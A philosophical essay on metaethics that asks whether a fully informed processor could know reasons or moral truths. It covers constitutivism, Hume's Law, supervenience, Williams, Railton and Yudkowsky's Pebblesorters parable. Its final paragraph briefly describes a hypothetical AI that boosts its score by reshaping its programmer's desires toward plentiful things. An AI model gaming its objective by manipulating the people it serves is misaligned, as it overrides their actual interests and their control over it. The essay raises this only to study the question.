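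Silverstein thinks it makes no sense for a non-agent to ask whether to become an agent, because only something that can act on the basis of reasoning can have reasons to act. We return to agency when we wake up, but nobody wakes up for a reason. Enoch might reply that shmagents have reasons for shmaction. Silverstein answers that we could just as well say that rocks perform "ractions", and we wouldn't discover any reasons for raction by saying so.

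He also offers an explanation of why the norm of agency has authority. On a constitutivist view, for a fact to be a reason is just for it to be suitably related to the aim of action, and no further norm has to endorse that aim. This claim would stop the regress, but Enoch doubts it, so it needs its own argument.

Paakkunainen thinks that the shmagent's question makes sense. A creature that never acted could still be a good philosopher, and it could wonder whether agents have any reason to be agents, just as a human might wonder whether bees have any reason to make honey. She also denies that the answer to an agent's question must come from agency's own standards. When a chess player who will lose her home if she wins asks about a move, the answer doesn't come from the rules of chess.

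Leffler's objection is more direct, because it involves shmagents who seem to have reasons. Leffler supposes that Korsgaard is right about human agency, and imagines Martians whose beliefs and desires move them without any universal principles. The Martians are intelligent and well informed. They notice that one course would be painful and another pleasant, weigh such facts, and do what the facts seem to them to favour. On Korsgaard's account they aren't agents, so they have no reasons. But they give every appearance of having them, and they could intelligibly ask whether they should become like us.

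Constitutivists could respond by counting the Martians as agents, which seems sensible, but then agents as such wouldn't be committed to the categorical imperative. Leffler considers the related charge that constitutivists rely on a thin idea of agency when they call it inescapable and a rich one when they derive norms from it. He thinks the charge begs the question, since constitutivists hold that there is only one relevant kind of agency and that it is rich. But the richer agency is, the easier it is to imagine creatures like his Martians, who have reasons without being agents in this sense.

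### Do we need a reason to be agents?

Paakkunainen rejects these defences of constitutivism, but she thinks Enoch's demand is misguided. She compares reasons with colours. A hundred objects may be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, and we don't have to find another red thing that makes them red. Similarly, the standards of agency might make certain facts reasons even if there were no reason to follow those standards.

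This seems right as a point about grounding, and it removes the need for a reason to be an agent, but it doesn't show that the standards of agency do ground reasons. Paakkunainen's tentative proposal starts from the idea that reasons are the considerations that good deliberation takes into account. If deliberating well just is deliberating well as an agent, the standards of agency determine what our reasons are.

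A jewel thief who deliberates well as a jewel thief gives great weight to the guards' lunch break, but that doesn't make it a reason for a robbery. The same is true of most other ways of deliberating well as something, so constitutivists have to show that deliberating well as an agent is different. Paakkunainen suggests looking for an account of agency that is plausible on independent grounds and matches our firmest judgments about reasons. A close match would probably not be a coincidence, but it could also mean that agents are by nature good at detecting reasons that exist anyway. She thinks constitutivism would be the better explanation if the account of agency didn't mention reasons, but nobody has yet produced an account that everyone agrees meets this condition.

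### A processor that can't question its aim

Ferrero's argument depends on the fact that agents are still exercising agency when they ask whether to be agents. Nothing similar is true of a chess program, because it doesn't ask whether to play chess. Its aim is in one way harder to escape than any of ours, since it can't decide to do something else, but this is only a limit on what it can do, like a falling person's inability to stop falling.

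Silverstein's reply would more firmly rule out the program's having reasons. He says squirrels do all sorts of things but don't act for reasons, and therefore have no reasons for action. By the same argument, a processor that can't reason about what to do could have a goal and fail to reach it without having a reason to succeed.

Perhaps this underrates the program, which compares possible moves before choosing one. The philosopher James Dreier has proposed a very thin form of constitutivism, on which agents are disposed to deliberate by the rule of taking the acknowledged means to their desired ends. If searching for a checkmate counts as deliberating in this way, the program may be an agent. But so may the robot that steals food, if it plans its thefts. A constitutivism thin enough to include the chess program will therefore have trouble explaining why the robot has no reason to steal.

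An agent may be able to question an aim that it can't give up. If Velleman is right, people can't act without wanting to understand themselves, but they can still ask whether self-understanding is worth having. A machine could also have a permanent aim and be able to question it. If it only printed the sentence "Why should I win?", it would be like Ferrero's parrot. It would have to be able to treat the question as open and let the answer affect what it did.

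Constitutivist arguments would apply to a machine like that as well as they apply to us. But any reasons it had would come from being an agent, not from wanting to win at chess. Winning would be one goal among others, and the machine might find that it had good reason to lose a game, for example to cheer up a child.

### Is there any authority to explain?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that "really" having a reason involves more than meeting or failing a standard. Philosophers disagree about whether it does and, if so, what more it involves.

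Suppose morality requires you to stay and help, but prudence requires you to take the money and run. You could toss a coin, but that would be arbitrary. *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity* (McPherson and Plunkett 2024) discusses McPherson's earlier proposal that what you authoritatively ought to do is whatever you must do to succeed at the activity of choosing non-arbitrarily. This is itself a constitutivist account, so someone like Enoch would presumably ask what is so good about choosing non-arbitrarily.

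McPherson and Plunkett also raise, without endorsing, a possibility they call Discord: there may be several equally good ways to spell out what authority is, and these may conflict. Suppose your boss is a bigot who will make your life miserable if he notices you are indignant. Indignation is the fitting response to his bigotry, but it may be best for you not to feel it. If settling what to do and fitting the facts are both kinds of authority, neither verdict need take priority. A processor could then conceivably fall under one kind and not the other.

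Daniel Wodak defends authoritative normativity by treating merely formal rules as something like fiction. According to McPherson and Plunkett, he thinks saying what the rules of a treehouse require is like saying that Sherlock Holmes is a detective. If the chess program's standard is merely formal, then "The program ought to move its queen" is true only in the way that "Sherlock Holmes is a detective" is true. McPherson and Plunkett object that judgments about fitting emotions would be much harder to regard as fiction, so the approach doesn't settle how many kinds of real authority there are.

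In *The Authority of Formality*, Woods (2018) argues that dividing standards into authoritative ones and the rest is too simple. Breaking a rule of "schmetiquette", an imaginary set of rules slightly different from those of etiquette, doesn't matter. But we do take rudeness seriously, even if we don't think etiquette has the authority of morality. Woods thinks this is because etiquette is in force for us, since we treat it as a guide to what to do, and that this gives us reasons to respect it.

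This suggests that a processor could have a source of reasons between mere correctness and full authority. But these reasons come from people taking a standard seriously, not from the standard itself. A rule can control everything a machine does without the machine taking it seriously, so we would have to show that a processor could take its rules seriously.

Woods doubts that even morality provides reasons entirely by itself. He still thinks there is a question about what to do after we have applied all the particular standards. We can ask, "Morality favours it, but should I do it?", and the question still makes sense when we add prudence, etiquette and so on.

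Howard and Laskowski agree that this question has an answer, but deny that we need a special kind of normativity to answer it. On the view they prefer, moral and prudential reasons are just some of the reasons there are, and what you ought to do in the sticky situation depends on the balance of all the reasons. They think philosophers look for an authoritative standpoint because they picture morality and prudence as separate standpoints, each with its own way of weighing everything, and then need a higher one to settle conflicts between them.

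Howard and Laskowski argue that moral reasons can be weighed against reasons of etiquette, even if the two seem too different to compare, because large differences in amount can look like differences in kind. A dollar and a cent are both money, but winning a huge lottery changes your life and winning at the local bingo doesn't. They add that some reasons apply only to certain people. The Mafia's code of silence gives reasons only to Mafiosi who accept it, which explains why the rest of us can ignore it.

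An opponent can invent an "ought*" that weighs the same reasons differently, and ask why we should prefer "ought" to "ought*". Howard and Laskowski answer that only "ought" gives a true answer to the question of what to do, and that this question has a special connection with agency. Here they rely on an idea very like the constitutivist's, and Enoch could ask them why that connection matters.

If Howard and Laskowski are right, a processor's goal matters if it adds even a little weight to the balance of reasons, whether or not it has any special authority. This makes a positive answer to the title question easier to imagine but doesn't establish it, because an account of how to weigh reasons doesn't determine which facts are reasons. And if the Mafia's code gives reasons only to those who accept it, we need to know what it would mean for a processor to accept a standard rather than merely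 conform to it.

Derek Baker, a sceptic whom McPherson and Plunkett discuss, goes further. He thinks there are many standards and none has authority over the others. On this view, the program has a chess reason to move its queen, the robot has a stealing reason to take the food, and there is no further fact about what either really ought to do. The processor's standard would then have no less authority than morality, but the same would be true of a rule that requires winking every thirty seconds. Even so, computation alone wouldn't supply the processor's standard, because the customer and the locksmith can hold identical circuits to different standards.

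## Would complete knowledge include knowledge of reasons?

A processor that knew what the customer and the locksmith each wanted could tell us which of their two identical circuits was faulty. The fully informed processor knows what they wanted and every other non-normative fact, so perhaps it could also work out what everyone has reason to do. Ludwig Wittgenstein considered a similar possibility in a 1929 lecture, imagining an author instead of a machine.

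### The book of all facts

In *Lecture on Ethics*, Wittgenstein (1965) imagines someone who knows every movement of every body and every state of mind that anyone has ever had, and writes it all in a book. He argues that the book would contain no ethical judgment and nothing that logically implied one. It might describe a murder in full detail, including the rage people felt when they heard about it, but the description would put the murder on the same level as the fall of a stone.

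The book would contain many value judgments of another kind, which Wittgenstein calls relative. These concern whether something meets a given standard or serves a given goal. "This is the right way to Granchester" means only that you have to go this way to get there in the shortest time. So the book could include the fact that a circuit is bad at adding.

An absolute judgment still applies to someone who has lost interest in it, so it is more like a reason not to drive drunk than like a rule of chess. For example, if I tell you an outrageous lie and say I don't want to behave any better, you will answer that I *ought* to want to.

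It seems that you could read every page about the murder without finding the sentence "This was wrong", and that more detail about bodies and feelings wouldn't supply it. But Wittgenstein also claims that the book would contain every true proposition. Someone who thinks it is true that the murder was wrong will answer that the book leaves out a truth. Wittgenstein can't use the book to refute her, since he chose what to put in it. Likewise, the fully informed processor stores no normative facts because we described it that way, so the example doesn't show whether such facts exist.

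Wittgenstein anticipates the reply that absolute value might be an ordinary fact that nobody has yet analysed correctly. He says he would reject any analysis that made sense, precisely because it made sense. He thinks an absolutely good state of affairs would be one that everybody, whatever their tastes, would necessarily bring about or feel guilty for not bringing about, and that there is no such thing. But a driver can have an excellent reason to slow down near a school and feel no guilt about speeding, so there might be reasons even if nothing has absolute value in Wittgenstein's sense.

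### From "is" to "ought"

Wittgenstein's claim about what the book implies resembles David Hume's complaint that writers on morality move from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be the case without explaining how they deduced the second from the first. Philosophers now use "Hume's Law" for the thesis that descriptive premises never entail normative conclusions.

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior, who came from New Zealand, published what looked like a simple refutation. It uses two arguments:

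```
Argument A
  Tea-drinking is common in England.
  So either tea-drinking is common in England
  or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Argument B
  Tea-drinking is not common in England.
  Either tea-drinking is common in England
  or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
  So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
```

Both arguments are valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. If the "either/or" sentence is normative, argument A derives a normative conclusion from a fact about tea. If it isn't, argument B derives a normative conclusion from two premises that aren't normative. Hume's Law seems to fail in both cases.

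Nobody could learn how to treat New Zealanders from argument A. In *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by Gillian Russell, Pigden (2025) points out that the argument would be just as valid if it ended "or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". The difficulty is restating Hume's Law to account for such arguments.

Russell, in *How to Prove Hume’s Law*, does this with the logic of "ought". On the standard approach, something ought to be the case if it is the case in every ideal world, where a world is a complete way that things could be. (Russell calls the ideal worlds "superb".) Suppose we keep everything that happens in each world the same and change only which worlds count as ideal. A sentence is normative, by Russell's definition, if a change of this kind can turn it from true to false. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" is normative, and "Tea-drinking is common in England" isn't.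 Russell then proves the following:

```
If the premises are not normative and the conclusion is, then the
premises do not entail the conclusion, UNLESS whenever the premises
are true, the conclusion is true whichever worlds are ideal.
```

To prove this, suppose the premises are true and we could make the conclusion false by changing which worlds are ideal. The premises aren't normative, so they stay true when we make the change. The argument then has true premises and a false conclusion, so it isn't valid.

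Argument A falls under the exception, because once tea-drinking is common, the "either/or" sentence is true whatever ought to happen to New Zealanders. Argument B has normative premises, because if tea-drinking isn't common, the truth of the "either/or" sentence depends entirely on its second half, which we can make false by changing the ideal worlds.

The exception also covers some more serious cases. Many philosophers think that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, the fact that nobody can be in two cities at once entails that it is not the case that anybody ought to be. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, objected to an earlier version of the theorem on the grounds that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". This follows from the definition of "ought", odd as it sounds, because whatever is true in every world is true in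 every ideal one. Russell's logic includes both entailments, and both fall under the exception.

The theorem covers every valid argument from non-normative premises to a normative conclusion, because if the premises stay true whichever worlds are ideal, so does anything they entail. Such arguments can therefore only reach conclusions that hold whatever the norms are. The processor can work out that nobody has a duty to be in two cities at once, but it can't deduce from non-normative premises that your neighbour's burns count against flipping the switch, because that depends on which norms are correct.

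This assumes that we can't learn from logic alone which worlds are ideal. It is hard to believe that "Pain is bad" is a truth of logic, though someone might hold that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* contrasts that sentence with "All bachelors are bachelors", which stays true whatever we take "bachelor" to mean.

There could be normative truths even if we can't deduce them from non-normative ones. Pigden notes that we also can't deduce substantial claims about the future from claims about the past, or general claims from particular ones, and nobody infers that there are no truths about the future. Similarly, he held that we can't derive conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, which doesn't make hedgehogs mysterious. *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989) separates the logical thesis from the claims that moral words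 differ in meaning from all natural ones and that moral judgments are about special non-natural properties.

Russell uses an example from David Lewis that is even closer to the processor. Two gods live on different mountains. One is angry and throws thunderbolts, and the other is generous and showers manna. Each knows every truth that we can state without words like "I" and "here", including which god lives where. But neither can deduce from these truths which god he is, although "I am the angry god" would be true if the angry god said it. So there can be truths that don't follow from a very large body of knowledge.

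### Two acts exactly alike

Another argument seems to show that the processor already has everything it needs. Suppose a bank manager wrongly embezzles a client's money, and a second embezzlement matches the first in every non-ethical respect, including the amount, the client's trust, the manager's motives and the consequences. It is very hard to believe that the second one could be right. Philosophers say that the ethical supervenes on the non-ethical, which means that there can be no ethical difference without some non-ethical difference.

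The philosopher Frank Jackson used supervenience in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) to argue that ethical properties are descriptive properties. Simplified, as Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, presents it, the argument goes like this:

1. Every possible right act has a complete natural description, which includes its relations to everything else in the world. Call these descriptions D1, D2 and so on.
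2. No act that isn't right fits any of them. Otherwise a right act and an act that isn't right could be exactly alike in every natural respect.
3. So, necessarily, an act is right if and only if it is D1 or D2 or one of the others.
4. If two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are the same property.
5. So rightness is the natural property of being D1 or D2 or one of the others.

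If the first three steps are correct, a complete natural description of an act fixes whether it is right. Jackson started with a claim about whole worlds, that no two of them could differ only ethically. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objected that this claim is too weak for the argument and that the stronger claims that would suffice are more doubtful. Suikkanen's version uses a stronger claim, about individual acts. The case of the bank manager supports it, and most non-naturalists accept it anyway.

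So a complete description fixes which acts are right, but logic doesn't let us deduce which acts are right from the description. These claims are compatible. Nothing could be gold without being made of atoms with 79 protons, and nothing made of such atoms could fail to be gold. But you can't deduce "This ring is gold" from a report about protons by logic alone, because you also need to know what gold is, which chemists had to find out. In the same way, Pigden says, it might be necessary that any act with a certain description is wrong without this being a truth of logic. The facts about the embezzlement could then leave no room for its being right, even though nobody could deduce that it was wrong. (Supervenience also says only that two sorts of facts vary together. It doesn't say that one sort grounds the other.)

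Whether the processor would know about right and wrong therefore depends on what we mean by deriving "what follows" from its data. If it can use only logic, it will learn very little about them, but if it can also use conditionals such as "Any act with description D1 is right", it will learn everything. But these conditionals are about rightness, so whoever gave them to the processor would be giving it the normative knowledge we wanted it to work out.

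Jackson argues that anyone who properly understands moral words can work out the moral truth from the description. On his view, "right" picks out whatever property best fits the role that ordinary morality gives to rightness, once people have improved ordinary morality by reflection. *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* (2002) quotes his reply to the objection that a moral question still seems open after we have described all the facts. He says we can also doubt the result of a long addition, because we might have made a mistake. If he is right, the processor could work out moral truths as an adder works out sums, only with much larger inputs.

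Williamson doubts that ordinary morality picks out a single property as rightness. If it places so few conditions on rightness that some property is bound to meet them, several may. The processor would then be in the position of Kripke's sceptic, who found that all your past sums fitted both plus and quus. Jackson could add more to ordinary morality to rule out the unwanted candidates, but the more he adds, the greater the risk that no property fits.

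### What would the processor be missing?

Non-naturalists reject the claim that properties are identical if they necessarily belong to the same things. In *Responses*, Derek Parfit compares being the only even prime number with being the positive square root of 4. Both necessarily belong to the number 2 and to nothing else, but they aren't the same property, at least in one sense of "same". Rightness could differ in this way from the enormous property that Jackson describes. Defenders of Jackson's argument say that Parfit's two properties are one, and worry that if they weren't, there would be absurdly many properties. Suikkanen thinks that intuitions about such cases lead to a stalemate, and that Jackson's argument doesn't by itself put any more pressure on non-naturalism.

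Suikkanen explains non-naturalism with a story. Suppose God creates all the objects in the world, with all their natural properties, and then rests. On the non-naturalist view, God still has to add moral properties and the laws connecting them with the natural ones. The fully informed processor's knowledge would be like a perfect survey of the world at that stage.

Parfit wouldn't put it that way. He thinks normative truths, like mathematical ones, can be true without any extra objects existing. But he would agree that the processor lacked a whole kind of truth, and a very important one. He thinks that if there were no irreducibly normative truths, nothing would matter, because we would have no reason to care about anything.

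According to reductive naturalists, the processor already has the normative facts but may not know them by their usual names. Parfit discusses an example from the naturalist David Copp, in which acts are wrong if and only if they undermine the general welfare. On Copp's view, "This act will undermine the general welfare" and "This act will be wrong" would then report the same fact about the world. They would still be different propositions, just as "Water is water" and "Water is H2O" are.

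If this is right, it was misleading to say that the processor had no normative facts in its store. It has the fact that the act will undermine the general welfare, which is the same fact as the act's being wrong. The processor might still not connect the two descriptions, just as someone might know all about H2O without having heard of water. But it also has complete information about how people use the word "wrong". If that is enough to show what the word refers to, the processor can make the connection.

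Expressivists would look for attitudes, such as concern, rather than information. In *Normativity*, Parfit retells a story by the philosopher R. M. Hare about a young Swiss guest who read a book by Camus and concluded that nothing mattered. Hare got him to agree that when we say something matters, we express our concern about it. Since the guest was concerned about various things, he couldn't sincerely say that nothing mattered.

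On this view, the processor could report accurately that almost everyone condemns murder, but it wouldn't think that murder was wrong, because that involves an attitude it doesn't have. Adding a chapter to Wittgenstein's book wouldn't give it that attitude. Parfit complains that Hare never tried to remind his guest that some things, such as suffering, really do matter. Hare would have said that he didn't understand what "really" added.

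Expressivists also have an explanation of supervenience. Simon Blackburn gives the example of someone who breaks a promise and makes people as happy as possible by doing so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, we can conceive of this act as wrong or as not wrong, because no natural description settles the matter just by the meanings of the words. But we can't conceive of two such acts, alike in every natural respect, only one of which is wrong. If "wrong" simply named a property, we might expect to be able to conceive of such a pair. If calling an act wrong expresses an attitude, we can explain why we rule the pair out as a rule for having sensible attitudes, since you would have no basis for condemning one act and approving of another that is the same in every natural respect.

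Realists can reply that being a natural property is part of the concept of wrongness, or they can deny that supervenience is a matter of concepts. *Naturalism and Normativity* takes up Blackburn's challenge on behalf of those who, like Parfit, think normative facts are of their own special kind.

The remaining possibility is that the processor lacks nothing, because there is nothing more to know. J. L. Mackie, an error theorist about morality, thought that moral judgments claim to describe objective values and that there aren't any. Someone who extends this view to all reasons will say that the processor knows why we believe that the neighbour's burns count against flipping the switch, and that we are all mistaken. Mackie also objected that we say an act is wrong *because* it is cruel, but nobody has explained what this "because" means or how we know that it applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia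 of Philosophy fairly observes that realists need to answer these questions, but that raising them doesn't show that realists can't.

### A processor that wants nothing

We also assumed that the processor has no ends or concerns. On some views, it therefore has no reasons of its own, however much it knows.

Bernard Williams defended such a view in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He argued that you have a reason to do something only if you could decide to do it through sound deliberation that starts from your existing motivations. These include your desires, loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction. False beliefs don't give you reasons. If you want a gin and tonic and the bottle in front of you contains petrol, you have no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, even if you think it is gin.

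Williams called reasons of this kind internal. An external reason would be one you had whatever your motivations were, and he doubted that any exist. In his example, taken from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If none of his motivations could lead him to join, even after he had thought it through, Williams would say that the family's claim is false, though they may have other good things to say about the army.

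On Williams's view, a processor that wants nothing has no reasons, because it has no motivations to deliberate from. It does have a complete record of what motivates each of us, and it can work out where our deliberation would lead. If our reasons are facts of this sort, complete non-normative knowledge would include them. However, the deliberation has to be *sound*. If telling which deliberation is sound requires knowing how we ought to deliberate, the processor would need normative knowledge to identify our reasons, and we would still have to explain how it could get that knowledge.

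Sharon Street's constructivism has similar consequences. She thinks that normative truths depend on what follows from an agent's own practical commitments, so there are none for an agent that has no commitments. She also accepts that some unpleasant characters have unpleasant reasons. An ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer and has no conflicting commitments, would have reason to torture them, for the same sort of reason that the robot in our earlier example might have reason to steal food. (Constitutivists hope to avoid this by finding a commitment that every agent has.)

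Parfit thinks such views are plainly wrong about agony, because we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony. In most cases Williams and Street can agree that we have this reason, since people in agony nearly always want it to stop. The views differ over cases like Parfit's man with Future Tuesday Indifference, who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. Parfit thinks he has a very strong reason to choose the slight pain. If the man is perfectly coherent and nothing else he cares about is at stake, Street has to say that he has no such reason.

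I find it hard to give up Parfit's verdict about this man, but it doesn't tell us much about the processor's own good. If the processor can't feel anything, it has no agony to avoid. The neighbour's burns are more relevant, because Parfit believes that other people's suffering also gives us reasons. The burns could therefore count against flipping the switch even for an agent who didn't care about them. This leaves open whether a processor without concerns could be an agent that has such reasons.

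### A lottery of values

If Parfit is right about agony, how does anybody know it? Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, points out that we can imagine aliens who sincerely believe that suffering is good, and to whom this seems as obvious as its badness seems to us. Parfit thinks normative truths don't cause anything, so on his view they can't have caused us to believe in them. Street argues that it would therefore be a striking coincidence if evolution had led us to the right values. She compares a realist who is confident that it did to someone who insists, without evidence, that she has won the New York lottery.

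Chappell replies that the comparison fails because a lottery has a mechanism that gives every ticket the same chance. No such mechanism selected the moral truth, so we don't have to treat every coherent set of values as equally likely to be correct. We can judge how likely each set is to be correct only by using the values we already have. Parfit made a similar point with the example of a whimsical despot who orders us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the correct time. We couldn't do it, but the clock might still be right.

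I think this is a good defence of our own moral beliefs, but the fully informed processor can't use it. Chappell says that a moral blank slate would have no basis for judging whether evolution was likely to lead us astray. The processor is such a blank slate. It could list all the coherent sets of values, including the aliens', and explain how each might evolve. But if it has no tendency to find any of them more credible than the others, it can't use its data to choose between them.

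Chappell suggests that only agents with a "fitting" psychology can know moral truths, and that such a psychology includes taking the badness of pain as a provisional starting point. Engineers could perhaps give a processor this starting point, but they would be relying on their own judgment about pain, and any moral knowledge the processor had would depend on more than the non-normative facts.

In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith offers a way around the difficulty. He allows that we may always have a reason to want to avoid agony, but rejects Parfit's view that this makes the idea of a reason impossible to analyse. Smith starts from reasons for belief, which he thinks we can explain in terms of evidence. He then borrows Judith Thomson's proposal that many states of mind have conditions under which they are correct. A belief is correct if it is true, trust is correct if the person is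 trustworthy, and a desire is correct if its object is desirable. On this view, a reason for being in one of these states is evidence that its condition holds.

On Smith's proposal, a reason to want to avoid agony is evidence that avoiding agony is desirable. The processor is very good at assessing evidence, but it first has to know what would make something desirable. If "desirable" just means "such that we have reason to desire it", the proposal is circular. It helps the processor only if someone can explain desirability without appealing to reasons.

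### What you would want if you knew everything

One account explains what is good for a person in terms of what she would want if she were fully informed. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives an influential version. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, but plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better.

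Railton asks us to imagine Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of his body, mind and circumstances, and no mistakes in his reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids rather than milk, so clear fluids, and not milk, are good for Lonnie.

It matters that Lonnie-Plus is choosing for Lonnie and not for himself. Suppose Lonnie is thinking of buying a guidebook. Lonnie-Plus has no use for one because he already knows everything in it, but he can see it would be useful to Lonnie.

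This theory seems well suited to the processor. What somebody would want if he knew more is an ordinary, though very complicated, psychological fact, so a fully informed processor should be able to work it out. (Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed something similar for humanity as a whole.) But information alone doesn't produce the answer, because the processor has as much information as Lonnie-Plus and wants nothing for Lonnie or anyone else. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to get better because he started out with Lonnie's desires and concerns. The theory therefore doesn't imply that anything is good for a processor that starts with no desires or concerns.

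The theory also runs into problems when applied to people. David Sobel (1994) argued that there may be no single point of view from which someone could appreciate all the lives open to her. Comparing two lives properly seems to require knowing what each is like from the inside. But if an Amish woman has never heard of most other ways of living, that ignorance is part of what her life is like, and someone who already knew about those other ways couldn't have her experience.

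We could let her try the lives one at a time and make her forget each one before the next, so that she comes to each fresh. But at the end she has to remember them all together and choose between them. Sobel doubts that she could still appreciate each life as she did when she was living it. He also worries that someone who knew so much might look at her actual, limited self as we might look at ourselves after a severe brain injury, and wish that she were dead, which wouldn't show that death was good for her.

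Connie Rosati (1995) questioned the authority of the fully informed person. Taking in so much knowledge would require powers of memory and imagination far beyond ours, and would probably change a person's character. Her reactions would also depend on her other traits, since a timid person and a bold one may draw different lessons from the same facts about mountaineering. So we have to decide which traits she should keep, and it is hard to see how we could do that without already having a view about what is good for her. Even then, the actual person can ask why she should care about the wishes of someone so unlike herself.

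A defender can reply that we rarely need to compare whole lives. Lonnie has to choose between milk and water, and Lonnie-Plus needs only some facts about digestion to advise him. Lonnie-Plus would still be recognisably Lonnie, and it would be strange for Lonnie to dismiss his advice. Railton could also point out that most people care about what they would want if they knew more, which is why they consult doctors and read reviews.

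I think this works for Lonnie because he already wants to feel better, and the information only tells him how. It works less well for someone deciding whether to leave the Amish, because the choice may change what she cares about. If we give her only the relevant information, we have to say what makes it relevant, and "whatever would help her choose well" isn't an answer the processor could use. If we give her all the information, she becomes the kind of person whose authority Rosati questioned.

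## Could moral truth be the output of a computation?

The fully informed processor had no moral starting point, so it couldn't work out from its facts which set of values was correct. In 1999 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently intelligent machine wouldn't need a starting point. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), he recalls believing that he knew nothing about morality himself, but that he expected a superintelligence to work it out.

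He later decided that this made no sense. To build such a machine, you have to write some program, and if you know nothing about morality, you have no grounds for expecting one program to discover it rather than another. He borrows a remark from the philosopher Donald Davidson that if you think beavers are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds, you aren't thinking about beavers at all, so you don't have false beliefs about them. Similarly, you have to know something about morality before you can be wrong about the rest of it.

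Yudkowsky's solution was to take our own minds as the starting point. In a series of 2008 blog posts, he proposed that "right" refers to the output of a fixed computation, which human brains carry out imperfectly.

### Pebbles in a rectangle

Suppose someone arranges pebbles in a rectangular grid, with 19 along one side and 103 along the other. You count the two sides, then multiply to find that there are 1957 pebbles. You have learned something new without looking at the pebbles again, and there were 1957 of them before anybody multiplied.

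Yudkowsky thinks that moral reflection can work by drawing out what follows from information a person already has. For example, someone sees a slave being whipped and doesn't immediately think that slavery is wrong. Later, at home, he imagines himself in the slave's place and concludes that it is, though he already had the information he needed when he left the scene.

The comparison also allows for error and agreement. If a cosmic ray makes a calculator display 1959 for 19 × 103, that answer is wrong. We can expect a hundred calculators of different designs to give 1957, because they all compute the answer to the same question. Two people who think separately about a moral question may agree for the same reason.

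In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky calls the moral question a "huge blob of a computation". It covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much more. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so our present opinions only approximate its output. Nobody can write this computation down, just as nobody can list the neurons in their own brain.

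Yudkowsky doesn't think rightness is unreal just because a physicist who examined an act wouldn't find it among the act's properties. He imagines a mind that automatically tags every group of objects with the remainder after division by 5, so groups of 2 and 17 both look "2-ish" to it. The group of 17 has no extra physical ingredient, but it is true that 17 objects are 2-ish and false that they are 4-ish.

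Yudkowsky also replies to G. E. Moore, who argued that goodness can't be a natural property because we can always ask whether something with that property is good. Yudkowsky says that "right" and "what this computation approves" refer to the same thing, but that we can't see this because we can't inspect the computation. That would explain why Moore's question seems open, but it doesn't show that the two are the same, since the question would also seem open if they were different.

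### Correct heaps

*Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008), a parable by Yudkowsky, helps to separate two claims. The parable supports the first claim, that a computation and its inputs determine an output whether or not anyone knows what it is. The second, further claim is that this computation is the one to follow.

The Pebblesorters are a species that cares most about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They are sure that 13 is correct, but they can't say why. A leader called Biko declared heaps of 91 correct, and his followers built them for centuries before wiser generations scattered them. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19.

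The correct heaps in the story are the prime ones, though Yudkowsky never uses the word "prime". Biko was wrong because 91 is 7 × 13, and the philosopher ended the war by showing that 1957 is 19 × 103. So the Pebblesorters make mistakes, correct them and persuade each other with good arguments. Their Heap Relativists, who think the rejection of 91 is only a fashion, are wrong about what their people mean by "correct".

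None of this gives us a reason to build a heap of 13 pebbles. A second species might build only the heaps that the Pebblesorters scatter, such as 8, 9 and 91. The two species could agree about every fact of arithmetic, including which heaps are prime, and still go to war, because arithmetic doesn't determine which heaps to build.

A superintelligent AI would see that a heap of 8 isn't prime, but it might not care. Most Pebblesorters think it would be safe to build one because anything so clever would see that the heap was incorrect. The fully informed processor might likewise not care about what is right. If it knew which computation "right" referred to, it could run that computation and report that we ought to save the child on the railway line, just as it could report that the Pebblesorters ought to scatter a heap of 91.

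The parable leaves open whether anything favours our computation over theirs. A realist like Parfit can say that the Pebblesorters are wrong about what matters, because people, unlike heaps of pebbles, can suffer. But on that view, the badness of suffering makes our computation worth following, and suffering would be bad even if no one computed anything.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that our computation has authority over every possible mind. He thinks no moral argument would move an AI that wanted only to make paperclips. If one of us asked why we should flip a switch to stop a train, he would answer that a child will die otherwise. That is a good answer for anyone deciding what to do, but a Pebblesorter who asks why she should scatter a heap will get an answer that seems just as good to her.

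### The pill

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. This would have made the view very similar to Railton's theory. Yudkowsky rejected the summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), using the example of two calculators. When you press 2 + 3, one is built to calculate the sum, and the other to predict what it will itself display. The second can't be wrong, because if it displays 7, it has correctly predicted that it would display 7. Yudkowsky thinks our moral thinking is like the first calculator, because we ask what will keep people from harm, not what we will end up deciding.

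He arrived at this distinction by thinking about an AI whose only goal is to give its programmer what he wants. Suppose 20 units of something the programmer wants weakly score 20 points, and 30 units of something he wants strongly score 60. If what the programmer wants is scarce, the AI will score higher by changing him so that he strongly wants something plentiful, such as iron atoms. Few of us would welcome this, so we evidently don't judge a future only by whether the people in it get what they want.

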